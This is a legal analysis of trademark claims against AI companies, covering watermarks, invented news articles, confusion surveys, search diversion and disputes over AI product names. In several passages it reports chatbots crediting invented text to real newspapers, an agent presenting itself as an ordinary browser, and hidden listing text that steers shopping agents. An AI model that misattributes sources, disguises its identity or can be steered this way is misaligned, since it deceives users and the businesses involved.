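In the California case over Getty's watermarks, Stability AI argued that the New York court had misread *Dastar*. The company's *Defendants' Response to the Court's Questions for Hearing* (2026) relies on a 2017 Ninth Circuit decision, which binds federal trial judges in California but not in New York.

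Slep-Tone, whose karaoke tracks display its logo as they play, accused a karaoke and DJ company of copying the tracks without permission and said that audiences would take the copies for genuine ones. This was an ordinary passing-off claim, because the copies carried Slep-Tone's mark. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because trademark law is concerned with the origin of the "tangible product sold in the marketplace", not of its creative content (Justia, *Slep-Tone Entertainment Corp. v. Wired for Sound Karaoke*, 2017). The court followed the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Phoenix Entertainment Partners v. Dannette Rumsey* (Rovner, 2016), which dismissed a similar claim against a pub, one of more than 150 such suits that Slep-Tone had filed.

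Stability concluded that *Dastar* can defeat claims of passing off as well as reverse passing off. In its view, people who see a Getty watermark on a generated picture are confused only about who created the content, which trademark law doesn't cover.

Getty Images answered that Slep-Tone had been trying to punish the copying of its own tracks, whereas Getty's claim was not about copied photographs. Thompson (2026), in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd*, sided with Getty. She held that the generated images were goods in their own right, which Stability supplied to paying subscribers, and that putting Getty's mark on them was passing off. In her account, Slep-Tone lost because it never alleged confusion about the origin of any goods that trademark law recognises. Her order defines passing off backwards, as selling one's own work without attributing it to the plaintiff, but she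 put Getty's claim in the right category.

An earlier Slep-Tone case may offer a better reason for treating the two situations differently. According to Tushnet (2014) in *Phantom trademark of the Opera*, the court observed that the logo on a copied track correctly shows where the track came from, since Slep-Tone had recorded it. A newspaper's name on an invented article, or Getty's on a generated picture, gives a false source.

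Stability's argument still has some force because of the word "tangible". A picture that a subscriber downloads is at least something like a product, but a chatbot's answer is harder to describe that way. If the product is instead the chatbot service, hardly anyone thinks the Guardian runs it, so publishers would have to rely more on the part of section 43(a) that covers affiliation and approval. They would have to argue that readers think the newspaper has agreed to let its articles appear there.

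### False claims to be first

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit extended *Dastar* further in a dispute about picnic coolers. Igloo had advertised its 2019 Recool as "the world's first eco sensitive cooler", made entirely from biodegradable materials. Vericool had released a biodegradable cooler in 2017 and sued for false advertising under section 43(a)(1)(B), which, among other things, forbids misrepresenting a product's "characteristics".

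In *Vericool World, LLC v. Igloo Products Corp*, Nelson (2026) wrote for a two-to-one majority that this wasn't enough, even if Igloo's statement was false. A "characteristic" has to be something observable about the product, and nobody can tell by examining a cooler whether it was the first on the market. The majority also suspected Vericool of using trademark law to get what it had failed to get through patent law. The patent office had rejected many of its claims, partly because of a 1923 application for similar plant-fibre packaging.

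Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing among other things that some buyers want to reward the company that invented a greener product. In *9th Circuit applies Dastar to bar false advertising liability*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) finds the majority's result broadly persuasive but not its test. She asks what "observable" would mean for a label such as "union made". She prefers another test from the same opinion, based on whether a statement concerns the ideas behind a product or the qualities of the product itself.

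For publishers, the main effect of *Vericool* is probably to block false-advertising claims in the western states when a chatbot presents a newspaper's scoop as its own discovery. *Dastar* already blocks a claim about origin in that situation. Publishers may still have a claim over invented articles, because Nelson said that a company may be liable for misrepresenting who physically produced a good. He also left room for claims in which "first" implies something about the product. Vericool might have had such a claim if it had shown that Igloo's slogan made customers doubt that Vericool's own cooler was biodegradable, but it raised that theory too late.

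### Dilution claims

Some publishers have sued for trademark dilution, which does not require proof of confusion. The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI includes a claim that chatbots dilute its trademarks by attaching them to inaccurate text. A dilution claim requires the mark to have been famous already when the defendant began using it.

So far, disputes over dilution have mostly been about whether the trademarks are famous. In the 2025 ruling in the Times's case, the court accepted that the complaint before it adequately alleged fame, citing, among other things, the publications' long history, national circulation, millions of readers and many awards. The ruling lets the claims continue, but it does not establish that any chatbot has diluted a trademark.

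Stein returned to the subject in December 2025, in a suit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, which owns dozens of websites. Ziff Davis says that ChatGPT sometimes attributes content to its publications misleadingly or inaccurately. It claimed that seven of its marks were famous, but Stein let the dilution claim proceed only for MASHABLE, because Ziff Davis had said that Mashable operated "under the MASHABLE Mark" and had not said the equivalent about CNET, PCMag or the rest. Popularity doesn't explain the difference, since Mashable had 12.9 million visitors a month and the other six sites averaged between 3.2 and 23.9 million. Dilution law protects marks, and Stein would not assume that a well-known website meant a well-known mark.

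Evidence could easily undo the Mashable ruling. Thompson cites a California case in which a judge held, after a trial, that Pinterest had not shown it was a household name, even with 25 million users a month. National newspapers should find it easier to prove fame. Many of the local papers in the Cohere suit would struggle to do so, but the publishers in that suit did not claim dilution.

In December 2025, the Times also sued Perplexity, whose AI search service answers questions from web pages. The newspaper alleges that Perplexity shows Times trademarks beside text the Times never published. This claim is much closer to the Cohere publishers' theory. It also suggests that retrieval doesn't remove the problem, since a model can misreport a page it has retrieved.

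### Would a disclaimer solve the problem?

Chatbots commonly warn users that their answers may contain mistakes. AI companies could argue that after such a warning no reasonable person would believe an article in a chat window was genuine. McMahon's order doesn't discuss disclaimers, though it accepts for now the publishers' related allegation that users can't readily tell that the output is inaccurate.

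A warning about mistakes does not cover who wrote the text, which weakens the objection. Someone who reads "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and remembers the warning may suspect that a date or a quotation is wrong, but has no particular reason to suspect that the newspaper never published the article. An invented title and date make the fake look more genuine, and the sentence introducing it contradicts any general notice at the bottom of the page. Cohere also undercuts the warning by marketing "verifiable answers" as a selling point of its models.

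Readers who understand how chatbots work can still be wrong about permission, as Smith found with Stable Diffusion's technically skilled users. A warning about accuracy does not correct a mistaken belief that the newspaper gave permission. The warning also doesn't reach everyone, because people copy text out of a chat window and send it on, and businesses that build products on an API may show their customers a different notice or none. Dilution claims do not depend on confusion, so a disclaimer is at best a partial answer to them.

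A specific notice, such as a line directly above the text saying that the newspaper did not write it, would be much more effective. A survey could test whether ordinary readers would notice and believe it. But a company that can add this line can also make its chatbot decline the request. When retrieval is off, Command has not fetched any article, so Cohere already knows that the text after the newspaper's name did not come from the newspaper's website that day.

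## How surveys measure confusion, and what generated outputs change

Smith had no consumer survey when she decided how Stable Diffusion's users would interpret a Getty watermark, and the publishers suing Cohere have not yet had to show what Cohere's readers believe. In American trademark cases, the usual way to measure confusion is to show the disputed product to a few hundred likely customers and ask them where it comes from. Before surveys replaced the practice, according to Diamond and Franklyn's *Trademark Surveys*, each side brought hand-picked consumers to court to talk about their reactions to a mark.

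### The Eveready and Squirt designs

Most confusion surveys follow one of two designs, each named after the court case that gave it credibility. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark litigator, traces their history in The Trademark Reporter (2023).

The Eveready design shows people only the disputed product. It comes from a 1976 decision of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Union Carbide, which made Eveready batteries, had sued a company that imported lamps labelled "Ever-Ready". Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who put it out, what made them think so, and what other products the same company put out. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% said the company also made batteries. The court counted those answers as evidence of confusion, since buyers don't need to know which company is behind a mark.

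Eveready interviews never mention the mark's owner, so respondents must already remember the mark. Guidance from the International Trademark Association (INTA) recommends the design for marks that most people in the target market can easily recall. Swann would also use it for less famous marks if the disputed mark is similar enough to bring them to mind.

The Squirt design, which shows people both products, is named after a case the Eighth Circuit appeals court decided in 1980. The maker of Squirt, a grapefruit drink, was in a dispute with Seven-Up, which had launched a drink called Quirst. Interviewers in Phoenix read the two names to 476 people and asked whether the same company or different companies put out the drinks. About 13% said the same company. Another 11% said different companies but gave reasons that the trial judge read as signs of confusion. The appeals court accepted the combined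 figure of roughly 25% as sufficient.

Swann thinks these surveys were among the worst he has seen. People buy soft drinks by sight, but the interviewers never showed respondents a bottle, and the question encouraged guessing because it did not offer "don't know" as an answer. In current versions, respondents usually see the owner's product first and then a line-up of several others, including the disputed one. The interviewer asks whether any of these come from the same company as the first product, and tells respondents not to guess.

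The Squirt format suits lesser-known marks whose products shoppers come across close together. If shoppers wouldn't see the products that way, the survey creates a comparison that would not happen in a shop. The makers of Buffalo Trace bourbon sued over a zinfandel called 1000 Stories, whose label also had a buffalo on it. Their expert showed people the bourbon for five seconds, then a row of zinfandels, and reported 46% confusion. The judge held that this did not resemble shopping for wine and accepted the other side's finding of zero confusion.

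### Respondents and questions

A confusion survey should question likely buyers of the defendant's product. When the owner of Domino sugar sued Domino's Pizza, it surveyed women who did their household's food shopping and asked what else the pizza company made. Sugar was the answer given by 71%. The appeals court rejected the survey because it had covered the sugar company's customers instead of people who might order a pizza.

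Judges also look for questions that suggest their own answer. Universal Studios asked people whether the game Donkey Kong had the approval of "the people who produce the King Kong movies", and the Second Circuit dismissed this as an obvious leading question. Many people would never have thought of the film without the question.

Some surveys have asked whether a company "had to get" permission to use a name. One New York judge allowed this wording, but another rejected it because it asks respondents what the law requires, and most courts have since agreed with the second judge. In the *Jack Daniel's* case, Justice Sotomayor raised a similar worry about parodies, because some respondents may wrongly believe that every parody needs the brand owner's consent. Swann disagrees, arguing that the parodist should make the lack of approval clear. Surveys of AI outputs would face the same dispute,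 as many people may assume that an AI company must have a licence for any logo its model prints. It is safer to ask whether the owner did give permission.

Most surveys also ask people why they answered as they did. Charles Henn, a trademark litigator writing in the same issue as Swann, would largely drop this question and rely on a control group instead, because people often cannot tell what caused their own response.

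### Controls and net confusion

Some people will give the "confused" answer whatever they see, because they are guessing or because one brand dominates the market. To measure how many, surveys include a control group, whose members answer the same questions about a product that lacks the disputed feature but is otherwise as similar as possible. Net confusion is the percentage of "confused" answers in the test group minus the percentage in the control group.

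A dispute between the cooking sprays Pam and Pan-Lite shows why a survey needs a control. Researchers showed shoppers photographs of six groceries, including Pan-Lite, and then asked them to recall the brands. Of those who gave a name for the cooking spray, 45% said Pam. When other shoppers saw the same groceries with a different rival in Pan-Lite's place, 7% still said Pam, presumably because it was the market leader. Subtracting that 7% gives net confusion of 38%. The original Eveready survey had no such control, and Swann suspects that many people said "batteries" because they strongly associate the name with them.

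A badly chosen control can distort the result in either direction. In a dispute over snack-bar wrappers, Kind claimed rights in a combination of six design elements. Its control had none of them, so the 15% net confusion might have come from one or two elements that anybody may use, such as a clear panel showing the bar. In a hypothetical from the law firm Banner Witcoff, Coca-Cola objects to a rival's red can with a polar bear on it, but claims rights only in the red. Under the usual rule, the control would keep the bear, but the bear may remind people of Coca-Cola anyway and make net confusion look too small.

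In an invented example, researchers show 200 people a generated picture with a photo agency's watermark, and 62 of them (31%) think the agency supplied or approved it. Another 200 people see the same picture without the watermark, and 18 of them (9%) think so. Net confusion is the difference, 22 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of (0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200) + (0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200), or about 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 14.5 to 29.5 points. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for errors caused by a leading question, a poor control or an untypical picture.

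Courts have no fixed threshold for survey results. Swann cites a 10% threshold from the leading American trademark treatise. The 25% in *Squirt* was enough, and so was a net 26% in a 1993 case about barbecue sauces. By contrast, 0.2% of respondents in a survey about Bailey's cigarettes named the maker of Baileys Irish Cream. On these figures, 22 points would be fairly strong evidence, and even the lower end of its interval is above 10. But judges often care more about how a survey was done than about its result. In a dispute over two books of moral tales, one side's survey found 36% confusion and the other's 6.6%, and the judge gave neither much weight.

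A percentage also does not distinguish firm beliefs from vague hunches. In experiments, Barton Beebe and colleagues found that the standard survey designs hide a great deal of information about how certain respondents are.

### Choosing which output to show

Every bottle of Quirst had the same label, so a researcher could buy one and show it to respondents. An AI service may give a different output each time, even for the same prompt. The researcher therefore has to choose the prompts, how many outputs to generate, and which ones to show respondents, and each choice can bias the result.

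The prompts should come from real users, since Smith disregarded test prompts that Getty had contrived to produce watermarks. The best source is the AI company's records, which a plaintiff can usually get only through discovery.

A small sample of outputs can easily miss rare events. If none of n images contains a watermark, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. In its London test, Stability got 4,000 images without watermarks from each model version, so the upper limit for each version is 0.075%. At that rate, about 180,000 of DreamStudio's 243 million images would have had a watermark. The real upper limit is higher, because Stability used only 1,000 prompts and images from the same prompt tend to be alike.

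The plaintiff will want to show respondents the clearest watermark, and the defendant the most garbled. According to Swann, under American law a good survey of one product can also cover others that share its "common and prominent features", so a brand owner need not test every variation. This works better for invented articles than for watermarks, which vary much more between outputs. Drawing at random from all the watermarked outputs would be fairer than letting either side choose.

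### Which figure the legal test asks about

Suppose that 2% of the service's outputs have the watermark. If the 22-point figure from the invented example holds for all of them, the watermark causes confusion in 0.02 × 0.22 = 0.0044, or 0.44%, of all outputs. The plaintiff will quote the 22% rate for watermarked outputs, and the defendant will quote the 0.44% rate for all outputs.

The 2% is also an estimate. If it came from finding 20 watermarks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%. With both sources of error included, the combined figure would be roughly 0.2% to 0.7%.

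The plaintiff has the better argument on whether there was any infringement. Infringement depends on whether the defendant's use of a mark is likely to confuse, and an output without the mark does not use it. If a factory sewed a false label into 2% of its handbags, the other 98% would not affect whether the label was deceptive. The percentages in earlier cases are also shares of people who saw the disputed product, so 0.44% is not comparable to a 10% threshold. Smith took a similar approach in London by judging particular pictures.

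The defendant can reply that a plaintiff must show likely confusion among an appreciable number of ordinary buyers, and that the product they buy is the whole service. McMahon left open how many of Cohere's readers were misled. But even on this argument, 0.44% is the wrong figure, because it is a share of outputs and the legal test is how many buyers are likely to be confused. Someone who generates 100 pictures has an 87% chance of seeing at least one watermark, if each picture independently has a 2% chance. In practice, people who type certain phrases would get most of the watermarks, so some users would see them constantly and others never.

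The overall rate matters more for the remedy because it affects how much money is at stake, whether an order to stop is worth making, and whether the problem is too trivial for a court to address. A good study would therefore report both figures and the share of users who saw the mark.

### A survey of invented articles

No standard design exists for this yet, but the usual rules can be adapted. For a chatbot that invents articles under the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's name, a survey could work like this:

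1. Get a random sample of real prompts in which users asked for news articles, all from one period and one version of the model. If the company's records are out of reach, ask neutral participants to look up news with the chatbot and record what they type.
2. Run each prompt several times with the settings that users had. Two people who don't know which side is paying check every output for articles that the named newspaper never published. This gives the rate.
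3. Draw 20 of the affected outputs at random.
4. Make a control version of each output in which an invented newspaper's name replaces the Star-Telegram's. Leave the headline, text and layout alone.
5. Make another version that keeps the Star-Telegram's name but adds a line directly above the article saying that the newspaper did not write it.
6. Recruit 1,200 adults who use chatbots to look up news, and assign them at random to the original, control or notice version, with 400 in each group. Each person sees one output.
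7. Show the output on a copy of the chatbot's own screen, including the company's name, the prompt and any usual warning. Leave it there during the questions, because a real user can scroll back.
8. Ask whether a news organisation published the article, the chatbot made it up, or the respondent doesn't know. Vary the order of the choices, and ask those who pick a news organisation which one. Then ask whether any organisation gave permission for its name to appear, and how sure they are of each answer.
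9. Count only the answers that name the Star-Telegram, and subtract the control group's figure from the original group's. The interval should allow for differences between the 20 outputs as well as between people.

The usual Eveready question, "Who put this out?", would not work here because the newspaper's name is on the article, and respondents could repeat the name without believing the newspaper published it. Survey experts call this a reading test and disagree about how much it matters for ordinary products. Step 8 avoids the problem by asking whether the article is genuine before asking who published it. Respondents don't have to be good at spotting AI writing, because the survey measures only what they believe about this article.

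The version with the invented newspaper controls for people who would name the Star-Telegram for any story about Fort Worth. The version with a notice tests the remedy the AI company could most easily adopt. If most people shown that version still think the article is genuine, a notice isn't enough.

When a survey tests pictures, the control image can have an invented agency's name in the watermark instead of the real one. Getty's grey banner may remind people of Getty even with another name on it, so a second control without any banner would show how much the banner contributes to confusion.

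### Language models as respondents

A survey like this is slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask language models to answer in place of people. The strongest results come from market research. Maier, Rismal and colleagues tested this on 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). When asked directly for a number, the models gave an unrealistic spread of answers, so the researchers had them answer in words and used software to turn each answer into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting ratings reached 90% of the reliability of repeating the survey with people, and their spread was close to the human one.

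In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 decisions simulated by language models to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. In negligence cases, the models' judgments, like those of the human subjects, depended more on whether behaviour was socially normal than on its costs and benefits. Textbooks teach the opposite, so the models were not just repeating them.

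Neither study measured trademark confusion, which is a harder test for a model. An Eveready survey tests whether a name comes readily to an ordinary shopper's mind. A language model has been trained on text about a vast number of brands, and perhaps about Getty's lawsuit too, so what it recognises is weak evidence of what a shopper would. Asking it 10,000 times is also not equivalent to surveying 10,000 independent people, because repetition narrows the interval without removing any bias in the model. A fair test would compare models with human confusion surveys that had never been published, because a model's training data may include the result that 54.6% of people said "batteries".

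Even litigation consultants who like using simulated survey respondents don't yet propose using the results as evidence. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, suggest using simulated respondents to find ambiguous or leading questions before paying for a human survey. They warn that nobody yet knows whether a simulation will preserve or exaggerate any tendency of people in the underlying data to overstate their virtues, and they are running a study to find out. Another risk is that a lawyer can cheaply try dozens of wordings on simulated respondents and field only the one that favours the client.

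Reichert's *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* used a language model to study about 4,000 rulings on confusion from 2000 to 2025 by the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the panel at the US trademark office that hears disputes over registration. The model scored what each decision said about the Board's 13 factors for judging confusion. Two factors, the similarity of the marks and how closely the goods are related, predicted the outcome with 99.37% accuracy. Adding the other 11 raised this only to 99.79%. Reichert concludes that the other factors mostly don't affect the outcome.

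The scores come from the Board's own explanations of its decisions, and a panel that has decided to find confusion will naturally write that the marks are similar and the goods related. The study therefore does not show that a model could look at two marks and forecast the ruling. Tushnet (2025) adds, in *Reading list and comments*, that the Board considers marks in the abstract, whereas a court in an infringement case looks at how the defendant actually used them. Evidence of intent or of actual confusion seldom comes up before the Board, so its decisions can't show that these factors don't matter in court. A rule based only on the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods would also be little use for an invented article, because it would always predict confusion and leave out the context that the two sides are arguing about.

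### AI cases so far

No court appears to have decided a dispute over AI outputs based on a consumer survey. The case that came closest to a dispute over survey evidence, *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc.*, was about a company's name. In 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a rival could no longer call its AI products "Open AI". Both sides agreed that customers were confused, so neither needed a survey to prove it.

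OpenAI and its rival disagreed about whether the public had come to connect the descriptive name "OpenAI" with one company. OpenAI had not commissioned a survey for the case, and the judge said it didn't have to. The rival relied on OpenAI's internal research from 2023, which it said showed that few people knew the brand. The judge found this irrelevant because the sample included people who had never heard of OpenAI's products or did not use them. OpenAI's expert calculated that 60% of respondents who said they had used a product such as ChatGPT recognised the company. The result depended on whom the researchers had asked, as it had with Domino's Pizza.

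European courts may rely on surveys even less. In *Trade Mark Law, AI, Sustainability*, Senftleben (2026) argues that judges should stop relying heavily on evidence about how consumers actually behave, and should define the average consumer partly by what the law is trying to protect, including free competition. Courts would then not need to sample outputs, but they would have no check on their own guesses about what AI users believe.

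## Confusion before a purchase and lookalike AI products

Someone who asks a search engine or chatbot for one company may be drawn to another by mistake, then realize the error before buying anything. American courts call this initial-interest confusion. Judges developed most of the rules for it in disputes over web addresses and search advertisements, long before AI assistants began answering the same requests.

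### From a false road sign to a labelled advertisement

The leading early case is *Brookfield v. West Coast*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1999. Brookfield sold a film industry database called MovieBuff. West Coast, a video rental chain, planned a website at moviebuff.com and wanted to put "moviebuff" in its metatags, hidden code that search engines then used to work out what a page was about. The court ruled against both plans. People who arrived through the metatags would see at once that the site was West Coast's, but West Coast would still have "gained a customer by appropriating the goodwill" that Brookfield had built. The Second Circuit later quoted those words in *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. JAND, Inc* (2024). The Ninth Circuit compared the metatags to a rival's road sign that sends West Coast's customers to the wrong exit, where the rival has its own shop. The drivers soon see their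 mistake, but some will rent a film there anyway.

The same court narrowed the idea in *Network Automation* (2011), a dispute between two makers of job-scheduling software. One had paid search engines to show its ads to people who searched for the other's product. The court lifted a ban on this and held that a trademark owner must show that confusion is likely, not just that customers were diverted. It told judges to focus on the strength of the mark, any actual confusion, how careful the buyers are, and how the page labels and lays out the ads.

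*Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015) concerned confusion before a purchase on a shop's own search page. A search for MTM's military-style watches, which Amazon did not stock, brought up other makers' watches with no message that MTM's were unavailable. Two of the three judges ruled for Amazon without a trial because every result showed a photograph and the maker's name. The same panel had ruled for MTM three months earlier, before one judge changed sides.

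The Second Circuit reached a similar position in 2024. The eyewear company Warby Parker had bought its competitor's name, "1-800 Contacts", as a search keyword. Its advertisement was labelled "Ad", showed the address warbyparker.com, and led to a page with a light blue box much like the one on 1-800's website. The judges agreed that buying the keyword was a use in commerce, but held that it did not infringe by itself. They compared 1-800's name with what appeared on the screen, not with what the shopper had typed, and neither the advertisement nor the page showed that name. The claim failed even though the judges agreed that the good-faith factor favoured 1-800.

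Courts in New York still recognise initial-interest confusion. The Second Circuit criticised the trial judge for assuming that shoppers would study Warby Parker's page before acting, since diverting shoppers deceptively can break the law before they do so. If the diversion happens online, the plaintiff must show intentional deception, because people can correct a wrong turn more easily online than on a road. The judges also said that a near-perfect copy of a competitor's page might infringe the competitor's trade dress, even if it omits the competitor's name.

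In *Lerner & Rowe*, another case from 2024, a law firm's advertisements had appeared in 109,322 searches for a rival firm, and 236 callers mentioned the rival when asked how they had found the number. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a confusion rate of 0.216%, too small to matter. Many of those searchers never clicked on the advertisement, so using only those who did as the denominator would have given a higher rate. Judge Desai went further and argued that bidding on a keyword is not a use in commerce at all. Hartzler, a lawyer writing for the firm Katten, points out that if other judges adopt this view, the Lanham Act won't apply to such bids.

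### Is diverted attention a harm?

The argument for liability starts with the brand owner's investment. Customers who ask for MovieBuff usually do so because Brookfield made a good product and advertised it. A rival that uses a false signal to intercept them profits from the falsehood, even if they know the truth by the time of the sale. The customers also lose something, because returning to their original plan takes effort and some won't bother.

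Critics reply that shops divert customers all the time. In a 2004 Ninth Circuit case about banner advertisements, Judge Marsha Berzon imagined a shopper heading for the Calvin Klein section of Macy's who stops at a prominent display of the shop's own brand and buys that instead. Nobody has deceived her, and she may have got a better deal. A rule against this would let famous brands hide competitors when people are ready to compare. Eric Goldman, in *Second Circuit Tells Trademark Owners to Stop Suing Over Competitive Keyword Advertising*, reads the 2024 ruling as an emphatic message to trademark owners to stop bringing these suits.

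The two examples differ because the road sign is false and the shop display isn't. The case for liability therefore seems strong when the first impression is false and going back is difficult, and weak when either condition is missing. Search results usually list the real site nearby, but a person talking to an AI assistant may see only one answer and never learn that there was another option.

### When software answers, suggests or buys

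An answer engine is an AI search service that writes a reply from web pages instead of listing them. Suppose a user asks for the pancake recipe from a cooking site called Harbor Kitchen, and the engine prints a recipe under that name. Under McMahon's reasoning in the Cohere case, displaying the mark to a customer this way would probably be a use in commerce. If the recipe is Harbor Kitchen's, the name correctly identifies its source. The user knows they are on the answer engine's site and never visits Harbor Kitchen, which is diversion without confusion under *Network Automation*.

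If the engine has blended three sites' recipes and credited them all to Harbor Kitchen, the user's mistake isn't corrected before they act on it. This is ordinary confusion about source or approval, like the confusion an invented newspaper article causes. The doctrine of initial-interest confusion therefore adds little for publishers whose main loss is visits. Some have turned to other laws. In 2025 the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media each sued Google under antitrust law over the AI summaries it places above search results.

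A chatbot that suggests a rival is closer to the keyword cases. If a user asks where to buy lenses from 1-800 Contacts, the answer "Warby Parker, a different company, has a 15% discount" is like the display in Macy's, while "Here is the 1-800 Contacts site" with a link to Warby Parker is like the false road sign. "You can order your lenses here", with a link to Warby Parker but no company name, is harder to classify. In the 2024 case, 1-800's own advertisement, marked "Official Site", appeared directly below Warby Parker's, and shoppers could see from the word "Ad" that somebody had paid for the placement. A chatbot's one-sentence answer may include neither clue, so the labelling would favour the trademark owner more than it did there.

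Intent would be harder to prove, since perhaps nobody at the chatbot company or Warby Parker wrote the misleading sentence. In New York, 1-800 would have to look for deception in how the chatbot company built the service, for instance in a decision to sell unlabelled placements or to leave a known problem unfixed. In California, intent is only one of the factors.

A shopping agent also chooses the product and pays for it. Section 32 doesn't specify who has to be confused, and in 1962 Congress removed wording that had limited the test to purchasers. Courts still usually ask whether ordinary, careful buyers are likely to be confused. Here the buyer is the person who instructed the agent, and the agent is more like an assistant sent to the shop. Its errors matter because they can leave that person with a false belief or the wrong goods.

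The user's instruction determines whether there is such a belief. If a user asks for a particular brand and the agent picks a lookalike, a confirmation screen showing the real maker may correct the mistake before payment, which would make it initial-interest confusion. Without such a screen, the mistake lasts through the sale, and the trademark owner has an ordinary claim against the lookalike's seller.

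If a user asks an agent only for cheap contact lenses, a seller could persuade the agent to choose its product by filling the listing with hidden mentions of a famous brand. The brand may lose a sale, but there may be no human confusion, because the user never thought about the brand. *Brookfield* treated hidden words as infringing because they diverted people looking for MovieBuff, whereas these would divert only the agent. The Second Circuit has held that using a mark in an unpublished list of terms does not infringe. A false-advertising claim might fit better if the listing makes false statements, but it would still depend on whether customers were deceived.

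An agent might also favour a seller that pays its developer. Trademark law offers little protection against this conflict of interest, because the user can still know who made the product.

No American court appears to have decided a trademark claim over a chatbot suggesting a rival brand or an agent choosing a product. In the best-known suit about a shopping agent, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied on computer-access laws and complained that the assistant had misled Amazon itself by presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

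### OpenAI and Open AI

Courts have had much more to say about the names of AI products. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *OpenAI v. Open Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025. Guy Ravine, the founder of the second company, had bought the address open.ai in March 2015. OpenAI announced its founding that December, and within a day Ravine applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark. Since neither side disputed the confusion, the judge did not go through the eight *Sleekcraft* factors, but the evidence allows a reader to do so:

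1. **Strength of the mark.** "Open AI" describes a type of AI project, which makes it weak as a name. But by November 2022 three million people were using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2. In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the name "quite quickly, became ubiquitous", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins order blocking tech entrepreneur’s ‘Open AI’ website*. This favours OpenAI.
2. **Relatedness of the products.** Ravine's early tools were for discussing AI, while OpenAI built AI systems. In November 2022 he launched an image generator called Boom, and he also launched a chatbot called Ava. From then on the two companies offered the same sort of thing.
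3. **Similarity of the marks.** They differ by one space, which nobody can hear.
4. **Actual confusion.** Ravine testified that he had noticed it as early as 2016. Users had also emailed his company in the belief that it was connected with OpenAI.
5. **Marketing channels.** Both companies reached people through websites. This counts for little, because almost everyone now markets online, as the judges noted in the Ninth Circuit's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025).
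6. **Buyers' care.** Someone trying an image generator on a website has little reason to investigate who runs it, which makes confusion more likely.
7. **Intent.** Ravine bought the address before OpenAI existed, so he can't have chosen it to imitate the company. But shortly before the lawsuit, his site changed to look "remarkably" like OpenAI's, Reuters reported from the judge's 2024 ruling.
8. **Expansion.** The products already competed, so this factor is neutral.

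The factors show that people would confuse the two companies, but not which company has the right to complain. Ravine had used the emails and a rise in visits after ChatGPT's release to support his own claim that OpenAI infringed his mark. Gonzalez Rogers let that claim proceed in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Face ‘Open AI’ Trademark Owner’s Infringement Claims* (2025).

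She ruled for OpenAI five months later. Because the name is descriptive, OpenAI had to show that the public already linked it to the company when Ravine began using it for competing products. His early use didn't help him much, because one of his tools had at most 37 users in the United States and another had ten editors in five years. Gonzalez Rogers cancelled his registration for fraud because he had shown the trademark office a discussion site whose comments came from his own employee. She also relied on a case about the iPad. A company had run a list-making website called ipad.mobi since 2007, three years before Apple's tablet, but it could not later expand into cloud storage under a name that Apple had made famous.

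The dates may weaken OpenAI's case. In its 2025 ruling, the court counted ChatGPT's success as evidence that the public knew OpenAI by November 2022, and gave November 15 as the date OpenAI announced the chatbot. ChatGPT came out on November 30, two weeks after the date the courts had used for Ravine's first infringement. Judge Collins had made this point in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold an earlier injunction from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The majority thought DALL-E 2's popularity was enough, and it may well be. Bloomberg Law's *Owner of ‘open.ai’ Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025) reported that Ravine appealed the 2025 ruling that August. No decision on the appeal seems to have appeared.

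### Cameo, io and Gemini

OpenAI has been the accused party in two newer disputes. Cameo has sold personalised videos from celebrities since 2017. In September 2025, OpenAI gave the name "cameo" to a feature of its Sora video app that let people put their own likeness, or that of a consenting celebrity, into generated videos. Cameo sued, and that November Judge Eumi Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name (*Baron App, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*).

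Lee gave heavy weight to the overlap between the products, since a fan could get a birthday greeting from the boxer Jake Paul on either Cameo or Sora. OpenAI pointed out that Sora's videos carried a Sora watermark. Lee thought this didn't solve the problem, because people might assume that Cameo had become one of OpenAI's many commercial partners. There was little evidence of actual confusion, only some mistaken tags on social media and at least one misdirected customer inquiry.

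OpenAI also argued that "cameo" simply describes a short video appearance. Lee replied that the dictionary definitions concern appearances such as a celebrity's brief role in a film, whereas Sora's feature also worked for ordinary people and their pets. She suggested that the broader online meaning might have come from Cameo's own success. A longer-lasting ban followed in February 2026. OpenAI closed Sora in March and dropped its appeal in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). Cameo's suit was then still pending in the trial court.

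The dispute over "io" involves reverse confusion, in which a newer and more famous company makes people think that the original business is connected with it. IYO makes an ear-worn "audio computer" that people operate by talking to AI. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the designer Jony Ive announced a hardware company called io, which sounds the same. Although io had no product on sale, the Ninth Circuit held that IYO could sue because one was on its way. It also held that the announcement video might itself be an infringing advertisement. The judges accepted the reactions of IYO's investors, to some extent, as a substitute for evidence of consumer confusion. They also limited the order against using "io" to products similar enough to IYO's.

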